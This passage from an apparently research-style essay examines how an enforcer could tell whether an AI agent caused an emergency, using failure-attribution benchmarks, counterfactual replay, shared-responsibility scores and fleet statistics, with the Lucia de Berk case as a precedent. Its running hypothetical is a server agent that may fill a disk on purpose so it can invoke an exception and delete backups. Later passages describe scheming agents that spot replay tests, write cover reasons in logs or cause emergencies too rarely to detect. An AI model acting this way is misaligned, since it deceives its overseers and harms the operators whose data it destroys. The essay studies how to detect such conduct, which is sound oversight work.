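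They then looked only at failures whose decisive step the database check could confirm. The best of three fixed rules (always choosing the first, middle or last step) scored 44.2%, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. Guessing does so well because many of the runs were very short. This comparison covers only 38 failures, from a different collection than the 596, so it shows that the fixed rules lose their advantage but can't show which serious method is best.

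The 11.1% isn't a general rate either, since the same agent's rate was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on shop tasks. In other tests the rate ranged from 0% to 87.4%, the highest being for a different agent handling telecom support. For a coding agent it was 7.6% or 52.4%, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a failure that could no longer be repaired.

Their remedy is to subtract the score of the best fixed rule from the score of the method:

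gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed rule

On the short Who&When logs, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. AgenTracer scores 37.3%, a gain of 21.4 points. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published Who&When results, and six kept a clear advantage over such fixed guesses, including AgenTracer's on the short logs. RAFFLES, a system in which models propose and then check a diagnosis, had the largest advantage, with a score of 51.6%. On the Magentic-One logs, always naming the last step scores 12.1%, which is better than the best original prompting result.

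A tougher fixed rule, always naming the second step, scores 26.0% on the short logs. That is about as good as the best prompting result from 2025 with the answer supplied, but well below AgenTracer and RAFFLES. This check did not include the two systems from autumn 2026 in the table, but their scores also exceed the fixed rules by a wide margin. So some methods do extract information from the logs, though less than their raw scores suggest.

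### When there is no decisive step to find

These results are a problem for any version of the bar that requires the enforcer to point to a culpable act. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive act in the server case came on day 1. The database check instead depends on when recovery became impossible. After day 1 the agent could still have deleted the debug files, and after day 9 it could still have gone ahead with the expansion. Muting the warning on day 15 didn't prevent either remedy. By that test, nothing the agent did on those three days was decisive.

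Yet the emergency would not have happened without the agent's conduct as a whole. If an operator refuses the exception only when a tool finds a decisive step, this agent could use it even if it had planned everything. Worse, the rule would favour omissions, since an agent that wanted an emergency could neglect the disk and be less likely to leave an identifiable step.

Chen and colleagues' labelling rule offers a partial answer. If one agent makes a mistake that another is responsible for catching, they blame the step where the second agent fails to catch it. For the server, the operator could similarly make the agent responsible for checking free space every day. The enforcer could then identify each missed check without deciding which one made it inevitable that the disk would fill up.

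The labels also affect what a trained tool learns. If many omissions are labelled at the end of the run, the tool may learn to name the agent's last action, which in an emergency would be the request to delete the backups. Every agent that invokes the exception makes such a request, so naming it doesn't help the enforcer determine who caused the emergency.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished log can't show whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it, and that testing a diagnosis requires a replay.

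### From one failed task to three weeks of work

The tests cover single tasks, most of them short. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has some of the longest runs, with 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. In 28.4% of them, more than 100 steps follow the original mistake. The server agent could produce that many log entries in under two minutes, and its first relevant act comes three weeks before the emergency.

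Even in the tests, accuracy was lower on longer runs. On one set of inserted errors, the system built by Guo and colleagues found 78.8% of the decisive steps in runs of four to seven steps, but only 56.1% in longer runs. The method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues drops the oldest steps once the text exceeds 8,192 tokens, so a tool with this limit would lose the debug files first. At one 512-byte entry a second, 8,192 tokens is roughly a minute of the server agent's log.

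Many of the tests used GPT-4o or small open models, which are well behind the best models of December 2026. Newer models can read much more text at once and would probably score higher. But the tests would still include only logs of failed tasks, each with a responsible agent and a decisive step for the tool to find. A real emergency may have neither, for example if the customer caused the whole shortfall or a disk broke when nobody had done anything wrong.

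Suppose an operator has 100 emergencies and the agent contributed to 20 of them. A tool that must always name one of the agent's steps would wrongly attribute the other 80 to the agent. An enforcer needs a tool that can also return "none of these", and someone has to test how often it does so correctly. That test requires logs of emergencies that the agent did not cause, which these collections of failed tasks don't include.

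The tests also contain a mistake for the tool to find, such as a misread result or a wrong search. The server agent's log may contain none. Engineers turn on debug files, postpone hardware work and mute noisy warnings every week, nearly always without harm. A model that reads only the day 9 entry has little reason to flag it. If the agent was planning to fill the disk, it could also have written a sensible reason beside each entry.

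## Testing what would have happened otherwise by replay

A log holds only the history that happened. To find out what would have happened without the debug files, an enforcer has to produce that other history, and the most direct way is a replay:

1. Restore the system and the agent's memory to their state just before the act.
2. Replace the act with a different one, or with nothing.
3. Let the agent and the system run forward, many times.
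4. Compare how often the emergency occurs with how often it occurs when the original act stays in place.

The repetition is necessary because language models' output is usually partly random. The same agent in the same state may postpone the disk expansion in one run and start it in the next, so a single run without an emergency proves very little.

### Making the agent choose again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that examines a failed run one decision at a time. It keeps the earlier decisions fixed and has the same model make the chosen decision again from the same state. It then runs forward many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. The enforcer can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the agent's history, or swap in another model from that point on.

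Repeating one decision also repeats every later one, which can make a harmless step look like a cause. Suppose the server agent sends a status report on day 2. If the replay starts there, the agent will also decide again on day 9 whether to postpone the expansion, and in some runs it won't. The disk then has room, though the report had nothing to do with it. Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference. In the server case, that could be muting the warning on day 15, if an agent deciding again then would often free up space instead. Under the usual definition, the decisive step is on day 1.

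This method has a serious weakness as a way to enforce the bar, because it tends to miss deliberate plans. An agent determined to fill the disk will choose the same way nearly every time, so making it choose again changes almost nothing, and its choice does not show up as a cause. The same test would show a large effect for a careless agent that made one unlucky choice. An enforcer who suspects a plan should therefore force a different action. Even then, the agent may find another way to fill the disk, so the enforcer may have to replace its later actions too.

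### Shares for steps that work together

With the 150 GB import, the debug files and the postponement are both but-for causes, so each looks fully responsible. If the enforcer tests each act with the other undone, neither seems to matter. Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

Let v(S) be the probability of the bad outcome when the steps in the set S stay as they were and the model makes all the other choices again. A step's share is the average increase in v when that step joins the set, taken over every order in which the steps could join. In Shah's test case, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. So v is 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with one and 1 with both, and each step's share is

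½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for a third step that was irrelevant.

In the server case, the enforcer could compare the agent's acts with those of a competent agent. The debug files and the postponement then each account for half of the effect, whether the import is 150 GB or 300 GB. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's responsibility scores, these shares add up to the effect of the agent's whole conduct, so splitting an act into smaller steps doesn't change the total.

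Shah tested the method only on small artificial models whose answers were known in advance, and left out real tools with side effects. The number of possible sets of steps doubles with each extra step, so on long runs the method has to sample the orders of steps instead of trying them all.

### Separating a repair from good luck

An agent that failed once may succeed the next time by chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems and reran each task from the beginning three times. The same failure recurred in only 68% of the reruns. When they fed the system its recorded results up to a chosen point and let it run freely from there, the failure recurred 81% of the time. An enforcer who changes something in a replay and sees no emergency therefore has to find out how often the emergency disappears without the change.

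Not every method checks whether a correction succeeded by luck. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a model propose three corrections for a step and count the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success, so each step has three chances to pass by luck. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but they ran the corrected version only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted that the correction would have worked, which is weaker evidence than a replay.

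Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test with a proper control. It takes place in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents refund customers, cancel orders and correct stock records. When an agent fails a task, another model reads the whole run and names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the shop by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matches the record exactly. It then carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues alone. As a placebo, the program also restores the same state and repeats the agent's own action. The score, which they call causal repair, is

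(1/k) ΣY(t, a′) − (1/k) ΣY(t, a)

Here t is the step, a is the original action and a′ is its replacement. Y is 1 if a continuation completes the task and 0 otherwise. Each sum covers k = 5 continuations.

As a placebo, the program picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, and 27.7% of these continuations succeeded. Without this control, a worthless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes.

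Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures averaging 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3, but reached +47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking doesn't establish which model is best. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

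One run shows how a plausible diagnosis can be wrong. An agent handling compensation for late deliveries had sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models each replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five after the original email. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. All five continuations then failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the original refund, so this "correction" scored −60.

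Always naming the last step did well in Naagarajan and Streif's tests but badly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step, but +28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

In a second test, a supervisor model monitored the same 62 failing runs as they unfolded, mixed with 25 successful ones. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, it could let the agent continue or substitute one action of its own. It could step in only once per run, lost five points for doing so, and wasn't told how the run would end.

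GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five live supervisors. On the same failures, its effect fell from +45.2 in diagnosis to +30.6 in live supervision. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, were the two best supervisors. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear gap between them, so the weakness may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. An operator who wants a model to police the emergency exception should still test it on live decisions rather than choose it for its explanations of past failures.

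### A successful repair may not reveal the cause

Canale and Soulis warn that their score identifies a step where a correction would be effective, which may not be the step where the failure began. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would prevent the wrong payment.

This limit is important for the bar. If an engineer had added 200 GB to the server on day 20, the emergency would not have happened, whether or not the agent was to blame. An enforcer who searches for any change that would have prevented the emergency will nearly always find one. The replacement must therefore be something the agent should have done, according to a baseline the operator chose beforehand.

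Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that recur. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and at most one in five placebo runs from an early point could succeed. A strong agent rarely fails so consistently. In a trial with Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts produced only three repeated failures, and all three were too easily recovered to use. An enforcer can't discard an emergency for being a fluke. If the disk fills in only two of 40 placebo runs, the replay shows that the emergency was unlikely, but two emergencies are too few to establish much about what caused this one.

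### Agents that inherit their own work

Two experiments with coding agents replace all of the agent's earlier actions rather than just one step, so they come closer to testing the agent's conduct as a whole.

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of related bugs, 304 in all, from 54 Python projects. The agent starts each bug either from code with the correct fixes for the earlier bugs or from code with its own fixes. Across seven models and three ways of managing their memory, agents solved 58.9% of the bugs when starting from the correct fixes and 36.5% when starting from their own. The first bug in a chain showed almost no difference, as expected, since the agent had not changed anything yet. On the third bug, GPT-5.5 solved 75.9% when starting from the correct fixes but only 28.2% when starting from its own.

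Jin and colleagues looked at 663 failures on later bugs and found that the agent had solved 318 of the same bugs (48%) when it started from correct code. Where they could trace such a failure to a single shared file, the agent had changed too little earlier on about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects, and they ran five coding systems on it with two models each. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' changes. The gap was 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

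Most of that gap came from mistakes the agent had left behind. In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's code failed earlier tests before the next task began. When it passed them all and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers' (a difference of +2.7 points, interval −0.5 to +6.1).

The designs help explain why ChainSWE found a bigger effect. The fixes for its bugs change overlapping files, functions or classes, so an early mistake is likely to interfere with later fixes. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks don't depend on earlier ones. ChainSWE also kept only chains in which a model had solved more than half of the bugs from correct code, which removed many that would have failed either way. SWE-Maintain is useful to an enforcer because it separates failure on the new task from damage to earlier work, and because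 it measures chance variation by comparing first tasks, where both versions start from identical code. On those tasks, the results differed by 1.8 points, in the agent's favour.

Neither average shows whether the agent's earlier work caused a particular failure. Agents failed 1,605 SWE-Maintain tasks when starting from their own code, with the earlier tests included, and solved only 346 of those (22%) when starting from the developers' code. So even in a group where the agent's history clearly did harm, most failures probably had another cause. Some of the 346 are also due to luck, because each version ran only once. Agents solved another 66 tasks only from their own code. If those were all luck, and luck favored each version equally often, it would account for nearly one in five of the 346. To blame the agent for a particular failure, an enforcer would have to run both versions of that task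 many times.

### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Replay depends on restoring the earlier state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp consider replay necessary for testing a diagnosis. They want it to use the same agent and change only the part of the history under test. They also want a measurement of how well the restored system matches the live one, but they found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed.

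The paper's own experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model and took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies had identical hashes and agreed with one another in all 24 states. Yet they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

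The computer generated random failures from a fixed sequence of numbers, but the snapshot didn't record the computer's position in that sequence, so every copy started from the same wrong place. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 copies matched the live run.

The final grade never changed, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. An enforcer who looked only at final results would have missed the problem. But on a server with 12 minutes left, a few extra failed calls could determine whether the database stops.

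*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports similar problems after re-running the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the record on every check. Also resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised that to 68. Most of the mismatches this removed were only differences in printed text, such as login details that expire. But in four runs, the stored data differed even though the printed output and the verdict matched.

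Two reconstructions that pass every check can still behave differently later. In another run, Liu and Lu had a program log out and then use an earlier login to change a playlist. This worked in one reconstruction, but the app refused in the other because the earlier login there was the one the program had just cancelled. The checks had compared the databases and the output, but not which logins were the same.

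### Models, services and people that nobody can restore

An operator usually rents its agent's model from a supplier and can't control how the supplier runs it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to one hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four answers they compared came out the same. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 answers. The supplier may also update or withdraw the model before an investigation begins. An operator that wants to replay an agent months later would be safer with a model whose weights it can store.

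Running the model oneself doesn't always make a replay follow the original path. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents from the middle of their runs, using the setting meant to remove randomness. With nothing else changed, more than 90% of the restarted runs took a different path with one model and serving setup, and about half did with another. None of the 359 unchanged restarts altered whether the agent solved its task, but the agents almost never solved any, so the outcome was unlikely to change anyway.

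Gonuguntla's main experiment shows why an enforcer can't simply edit the log. After an early switch to a different model, 92% to 97% of the later recorded states no longer applied, because the new model had already done something else. Subtracting 120 GB from the server's total has the same weakness, because an agent that couldn't turn on the debug files might have copied the database to look for the fault and used even more space.

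A careless replay can also do real damage through outside services. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a replay system that substitutes stored answers for calls to the model but still sends the agent's tool calls to the live environment. A server agent replayed this way could delete the backups a second time. Only two of the system's ten test workloads ran to completion. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that payments, messages and deletions outside the agent often cannot be literally undone. The enforcer therefore has to isolate the replay and use imitations of the outside services, whose accuracy depends on how well they were programmed.

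Markets can't be restored either. Suppose a trading agent sells a large block of shares and the price collapses. If the enforcer removes that sale and replays everyone else's recorded trades, the replay will still include the other traders' sales, though some of them may have sold only because the agent did.

A replay can also leave out people's reactions. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of an assistant's replies and then replays the user's original messages, so the user can't react to the change. SWE-Maintain has a milder version of this problem. In one project, an agent made a small fix that passed the tests for that task and the next. The developers' later code relied on a definition that was in their own fix but not in the agent's, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the third task. Developers working from the agent's version would probably have written that code differently.

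A simulation can fill such gaps with assumptions, but its results then depend on those assumptions. If the enforcer programs a simulated engineer to respond to half of all low-space warnings, leaving the warning on will prevent about half of the emergencies in the simulation. A simulation is more useful for the parts of a system that follow known rules, such as how fast files grow. The enforcer can also use it to test whether an uncertain assumption matters. If the disk fills even when the simulated engineer responds to every warning, and also when they respond to none, the enforcer doesn't need to know what the real engineer would have done.

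### Replaying the full disk

To replay the server case from day 1, the enforcer needs the agent's model, its memory and the state of the server on that day. The firm's old backups may be the only copies of that state, and the agent wants to delete them on day 21. An operator who plans to use replay should keep separate snapshots that the agent can't delete.

Repeating three weeks of work would take a lot of time and compute. Replaying only the agent's decisions on days 1, 9 and 15, and calculating what happens to the disk in between, would take less. The enforcer can reasonably keep the 150 GB import unchanged, because the customer knew nothing about the disk. The table gives invented results for 40 runs of each version.

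| What the enforcer changes | Runs in which the disk fills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 of 40 |
| The agent can't turn on debug files | 4 of 40 |
| The expansion goes ahead on day 9 | 0 of 40 |
| The agent can't mute the warning; staff never respond | 34 of 40 |
| The agent can't mute the warning; staff fix the disk half the time | 17 of 40 |

Without the debug files, the share of runs that end in an emergency falls from 85% to 10%. With only 40 runs of each version, the true fall could be from about 60 to 90 percentage points. The excess-risk formula gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.10/0.85 = 0.88 that the files were necessary for the emergency. The enforcer decided which runs had the files, so confounding is no longer a concern. The results in the last two rows depend entirely on what the enforcer assumed about the staff.

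These results concern causation, not fault, but replay can also help determine intention. The enforcer could restore the agent as it was on day 9, remove the emergency exception from its instructions, and see whether it still postpones the expansion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose this kind of test. It requires only the model and everything the agent had read by then, so the enforcer doesn't have to restore the customer, the staff or even the disk.

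If the agent postponed the expansion in 36 of 40 runs with the exception and 8 of 40 without it, the exception clearly influenced the decision. That would be strong evidence against the agent, though not proof that it planned the emergency. An agent that knew it could delete backups in an emergency might have accepted a smaller safety margin without wanting the emergency. A scheming agent might also recognise the replay as a test and start the expansion in every run.

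## Small contributions that show only as a pattern

To run a replay, the enforcer has to pick a decision worth changing, and some agents may never make such a decision. Suppose a firm runs agents with the same model, instructions and tools on hundreds of servers. They usually leave 8% of a disk free, while engineers leave 12%. They forward low-space warnings a day later than engineers do and postpone disk expansions slightly more often. A competent engineer might make any of these choices on a given day.

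When one of these disks fills, the enforcer may well find that a wider margin would have prevented it, which makes the thin margin a but-for cause. But engineers sometimes leave an 8% margin too, and usually nothing happens. A competent agent would also postpone some expansions, and the enforcer can't tell from one server's log whether such an agent would have postponed this one. The agent differs from the engineers in how often it leaves thin margins, and an enforcer can see that only by comparing many servers over many weeks.

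### How many weeks it takes

The figures here are an illustration. Call one agent looking after one server for one week an agent-week. Suppose emergencies occur in 1% of weeks under comparison conditions, such as servers run by engineers, and in 1.5% of weeks under the agent. The number of weeks needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two weekly rates. With 0.01 and 0.015, this gives

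n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 7,700

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the agent makes no difference, the comparison will still show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true rates are 1% and 1.5%, the comparison will detect the difference four times in five. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) describe both as conventional choices in *Statistical primer*.

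The operator would expect about 77 emergencies in the comparison group and 116 under the agent. A single agent would need 148 years to supply the data, while 100 agents in each group would need about 18 months. The table shows how the requirement changes with the two rates.

| Weekly rate, comparison group | Weekly rate, agent | Agent-weeks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
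| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.25% | 27,900 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 784,000 |

Smaller samples can easily mislead. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), gives an example in which bad outcomes double from 5 in 400 patients to 10 in 400, but the difference is not statistically significant. Such a result doesn't clear anybody, because the statistics alone can't show whether it reflects no effect or too little data (Gan, 2025, *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*).

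The operator could reduce the number of weeks needed by counting something more common than emergencies, an option that Hickey and colleagues mention for trials that can't recruit enough patients. For example, it could count weeks in which a disk gets more than 95% full. If that happens in 10% of weeks in one group and 15% in the other, about 680 agent-weeks in each group are enough. The drawback is that an agent might run close to the limit and be very good at staying under it.

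### What the pattern proves about one emergency

Even a clear result is weak evidence that the agent caused any particular emergency. The excess-risk formula used earlier for the muted warning puts that chance at 1 − 1/1.5, or one in three. About 39 of the 116 emergencies under the agent would not have happened at the comparison group's rate, but nobody can tell which 39. An enforcer who applied the bar to all 116 would be wrong in about two-thirds of them.

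Courts have been reluctant to convict or find liability on such evidence alone. Green and colleagues quote a British judge, Baroness Hale, on a town with twice as many blue taxis as yellow ones. If a taxi runs somebody over, it is more likely to be blue, but the numbers don't prove that it was. In 1988 a Maryland judge acquitted Jane Bolding, a nurse whose patients were, by one official analysis, 47.5 times as likely to suffer cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients. The judge held that the figures placed her at the scene but didn't connect her to any crime.

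An operator deciding whether this type of agent should keep the emergency exception has an easier question to answer. The decision concerns future emergencies, so the operator needs to know only that the agent makes them more likely, and can withdraw the exception from every agent of that type without proving that one caused any particular emergency. But withdrawal isn't always the best response. If the agent leaves little free disk space because the operator told it to save money, the disks will keep filling, and the agent will no longer be able to act when they do. A rule requiring 12% free space would do more good in that case.

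### The case of Lucia de Berk

The closest human precedent is the investigation of nurses whose patients keep collapsing. In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a paediatric nurse, to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

Suspicion began at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague, where all eight incidents recorded on one ward (deaths or resuscitations the hospital considered suspicious) had happened during Lucia de Berk's shifts. Investigators then looked at two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked earlier. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the figures the trial relied on.

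| | Juliana | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

The law psychologist Henk Elffers assumed that an incident was equally likely in every shift, whoever was on duty. For each ward, he calculated the probability that a nurse with de Berk's number of shifts would meet at least as many incidents by chance. He multiplied the Juliana figure by 27, the number of nurses on that ward, because her record there had drawn attention to her. He then multiplied the three results and got 1 in 342 million.

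Meester, Collins and colleagues, two of whom had testified for the defence, explain in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (2008) why the last step was wrong. A nurse with an average record has about a one-in-two chance of matching that record in each ward. After 20 wards, multiplying those chances would give about one in a million, so the method incriminates anyone who has worked in enough places. It would do the same to an agent that has looked after 20 servers.

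They also object that Elffers used the Juliana data twice, first to find a suspect and then to test the suspicion. They calculate a probability of 0.022, or about 1 in 45, using only the data from the Red Cross wards and allowing for the wards' different incident rates.

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong kept all the data but dropped the assumption that nurses are interchangeable. Nurses decide when to call a doctor, for example, and some call sooner than others. An average nurse would have met m = 201 × 27/1,734 = 3.13 incidents in de Berk's 201 shifts. If nurses' individual rates vary around the average according to an exponential distribution, the probability of meeting at least 14 is

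(m/(1 + m))¹⁴ = (3.13/4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021

or about 1 in 49. With interchangeable nurses, the same pooled data give 1 in 3.8 million. The new figure also rests on a guess, since under that distribution one nurse in a randomly chosen pair has at least twice the other's rate two times out of three, and nobody had measured whether nurses differ that much. But if one untested assumption can change the answer by a factor of nearly 80,000, a court shouldn't rely on either number.

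The record was also unreliable. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) reports that the Juliana data were compiled in a hurry by people already convinced of de Berk's guilt, who left out some incidents and moved others from one shift to the next. One incident initially attributed to her was no longer counted as an incident after it turned out that she had been on vacation at the time.

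The appeal court said that statistics played no part in its verdict, but several medical experts had called incidents suspicious explicitly because de Berk was there. A doctor, Metta de Noo, and her brother, the philosopher Ton Derksen, campaigned to reopen the case, and the toxicological evidence about the death that had triggered the case was discredited. At the retrial in 2010, the judges acquitted de Berk and said that medical errors had shortened the patients' lives.

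### How suspicion gets into the count

The Royal Statistical Society's report is partly a response to this case. Richard Gill co-wrote both the report and all three of the analyses above, so it isn't an independent check on the recalculations, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic behind its warnings.

People can exaggerate a pattern if they classify incidents after they already have a suspect. In a hypothetical ward, a newly hired nurse harms no one, but deaths double from 100 to 200 a year for unrelated reasons. Unbiased experts would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years, which gives 10 before the nurse arrived and 20 after. If knowing about the nurse moves the experts to 5% before and 15% after, the counts become 5 and 30, a sixfold increase instead of a twofold one.

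*Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) applies one method to both the original list of incidents and a revised list from Derksen, which has six incidents in de Berk's shifts instead of 14. With the first list, about one nurse in 141,000 would have such a record by chance, and with the second, one in 1.6. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong reject Derksen's revision because it drops incidents that the court just hadn't counted as proven, so the second figure is probably too favorable to her. A reviewer who already suspects the server agent could distort the count in the same way, by calling a nearly full disk an emergency when the agent was in charge and a close call when an engineer was.

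Uneven shifts can produce misleading results even when the classification is fair. In another of the report's examples, 10 of a ward's 16 suspicious deaths happen while a certain nurse is on duty. The probability of a result at least that extreme by chance seems to be 0.017. But the nurse mostly works mornings, when more patients die, and adjusting for that raises the probability to 0.378. If biased experts then add two deaths to the nurse's count and remove two from the others, the probability falls to 0.031, low enough to count as significant again.

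The report also warns about multiple comparisons. With millions of nurses and doctors in the world, a one-in-ten-million coincidence will happen to somebody. Suppose an operator tests 100 types of agent, five of which raise the weekly rate from 1% to 1.5%. With 7,700 agent-weeks in each group, the tests will detect about four of the five. They will also wrongly flag two or three of the 95 harmless types as worse than the comparison group, so more than a third of the flagged types will be harmless. A common remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, but then each group needs about 18,400 agent-weeks.

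### Agents that get the worst servers

De Berk's managers rated her highly and gave her harder tasks. At about the same time, the hospital began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward. Green and colleagues think this helps explain why deaths there rose.

Operators are likely to do the same with agents, giving them the servers that keep breaking, either because they trust the agents or because they want to save engineers from being woken at night. Suppose emergencies occur in 0.5% of weeks on sturdy servers and 2.5% of weeks on fragile ones, whoever is in charge.

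| | Weeks on sturdy servers | Weeks on fragile servers | Emergencies | Weekly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 6,000 | 2,000 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 1.0% |
| Agent | 4,000 | 4,000 | 20 + 100 = 120 | 1.5% |

The agent makes no difference to any server, but its record looks the same as the harmful agent's in the illustration. Collecting more data would only make the false result look more certain.

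Comparing only servers of similar fragility would fix this example, but the operator has to classify each server as it was before the agent took over. An agent that habitually leaves little free space makes its own servers fragile, so classifying them by their current free space would hide the habit under investigation. The comparison also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as an engineer's hunch about which server will fail next.

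### Making the comparison fair

Random assignment deals with the unrecorded differences. If a program randomly assigns servers to the agent or to engineers, the two groups' shares of bad servers differ only by chance, which the significance test already allows for. Meester and colleagues note that even Elffers's basic calculation for a single ward would have been valid if the hospital had assigned nurses to shifts completely at random, even if some shifts were much riskier than others.

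The operator should assign whole servers for long periods, because an agent's choices have effects that last for weeks. The trial must then be larger, because weeks on the same server tend to resemble one another. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (w − 1)r, where w is the number of weeks per server and r is the correlation between them. With 77 weeks per server and a correlation of only 0.01, the required sample rises from 7,700 agent-weeks to about 13,600.

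The operator could also randomise the exception, giving it to half of the agents of one type and requiring the other half to call an engineer. If disks fill more often where agents have the exception, the exception is making agents careless or leading them to fill disks deliberately. This tests the reason for the bar more directly than a comparison with engineers does, and it doesn't require anyone to judge an agent's motives.

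The people who decide what counts as an emergency shouldn't know which agent was on duty. Green and colleagues suggest that a lead investigator should know the whole case and give specialists only what they need. For servers, the lead investigator could give them disk readings, leaving out names and the agent's own messages, whose style might identify the agent. A written definition, such as "less than an hour of free space at the current rate of growth", would leave them even less to judge. Emergencies should be counted from the server's records, not from how often agents invoke the exception, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by not invoking it.

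The operator also needs to decide in advance on the threshold, the length of the trial and what will happen to an agent that fails. Someone who checks the results every week and acts on the first significant one will have a false alarm rate far above 5%, unless they use a test designed for continuous checking. According to Green and colleagues, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and others suggested that monitoring death rates could have exposed Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted of murdering 15 patients, years earlier.

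A threshold can also be too strict. AP's *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (2026) describes an inquiry into the hospital where the nurse Lucy Letby worked. Letby is serving a life sentence for murdering seven infants and maintains her innocence. The inquiry found that the hospital could have saved some newborns by acting sooner. Withdrawing an agent's exception is a far milder step than accusing a nurse, so an operator could reasonably accept more false alarms. A 10% significance level would reduce the requirement to about 6,100 agent-weeks in each group.

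### What stays hidden

Almost no operator can collect enough data to detect an increase in rare emergencies. If an emergency occurs in one agent-week in 10,000, detecting a 50% increase takes 784,000 agent-weeks in each group, or 15 years with 1,000 agents in each. These may be the emergencies that matter most, such as the loss of a database and all its backups.

An agent that deliberately causes emergencies, but only rarely, is almost as hard to catch. If it causes one extra emergency every 1,000 weeks, the weekly rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, and the operator needs 163,000 agent-weeks in each group to detect the increase. A scheming agent that caused emergencies only when they served its goals could easily cause fewer than that.

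A trial that needs 18 months may also finish long after the operator has replaced the model it tested, and the result might not apply to the new one.

A comparison of totals can also miss the harm an agent causes if the agent prevents an equal number of other emergencies. If it prevents ten through careful maintenance and causes ten others that let it delete backups, its rate will be the same as the engineers', and observing more agent-weeks won't reveal a difference.

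## Contributions spread across many agents and people

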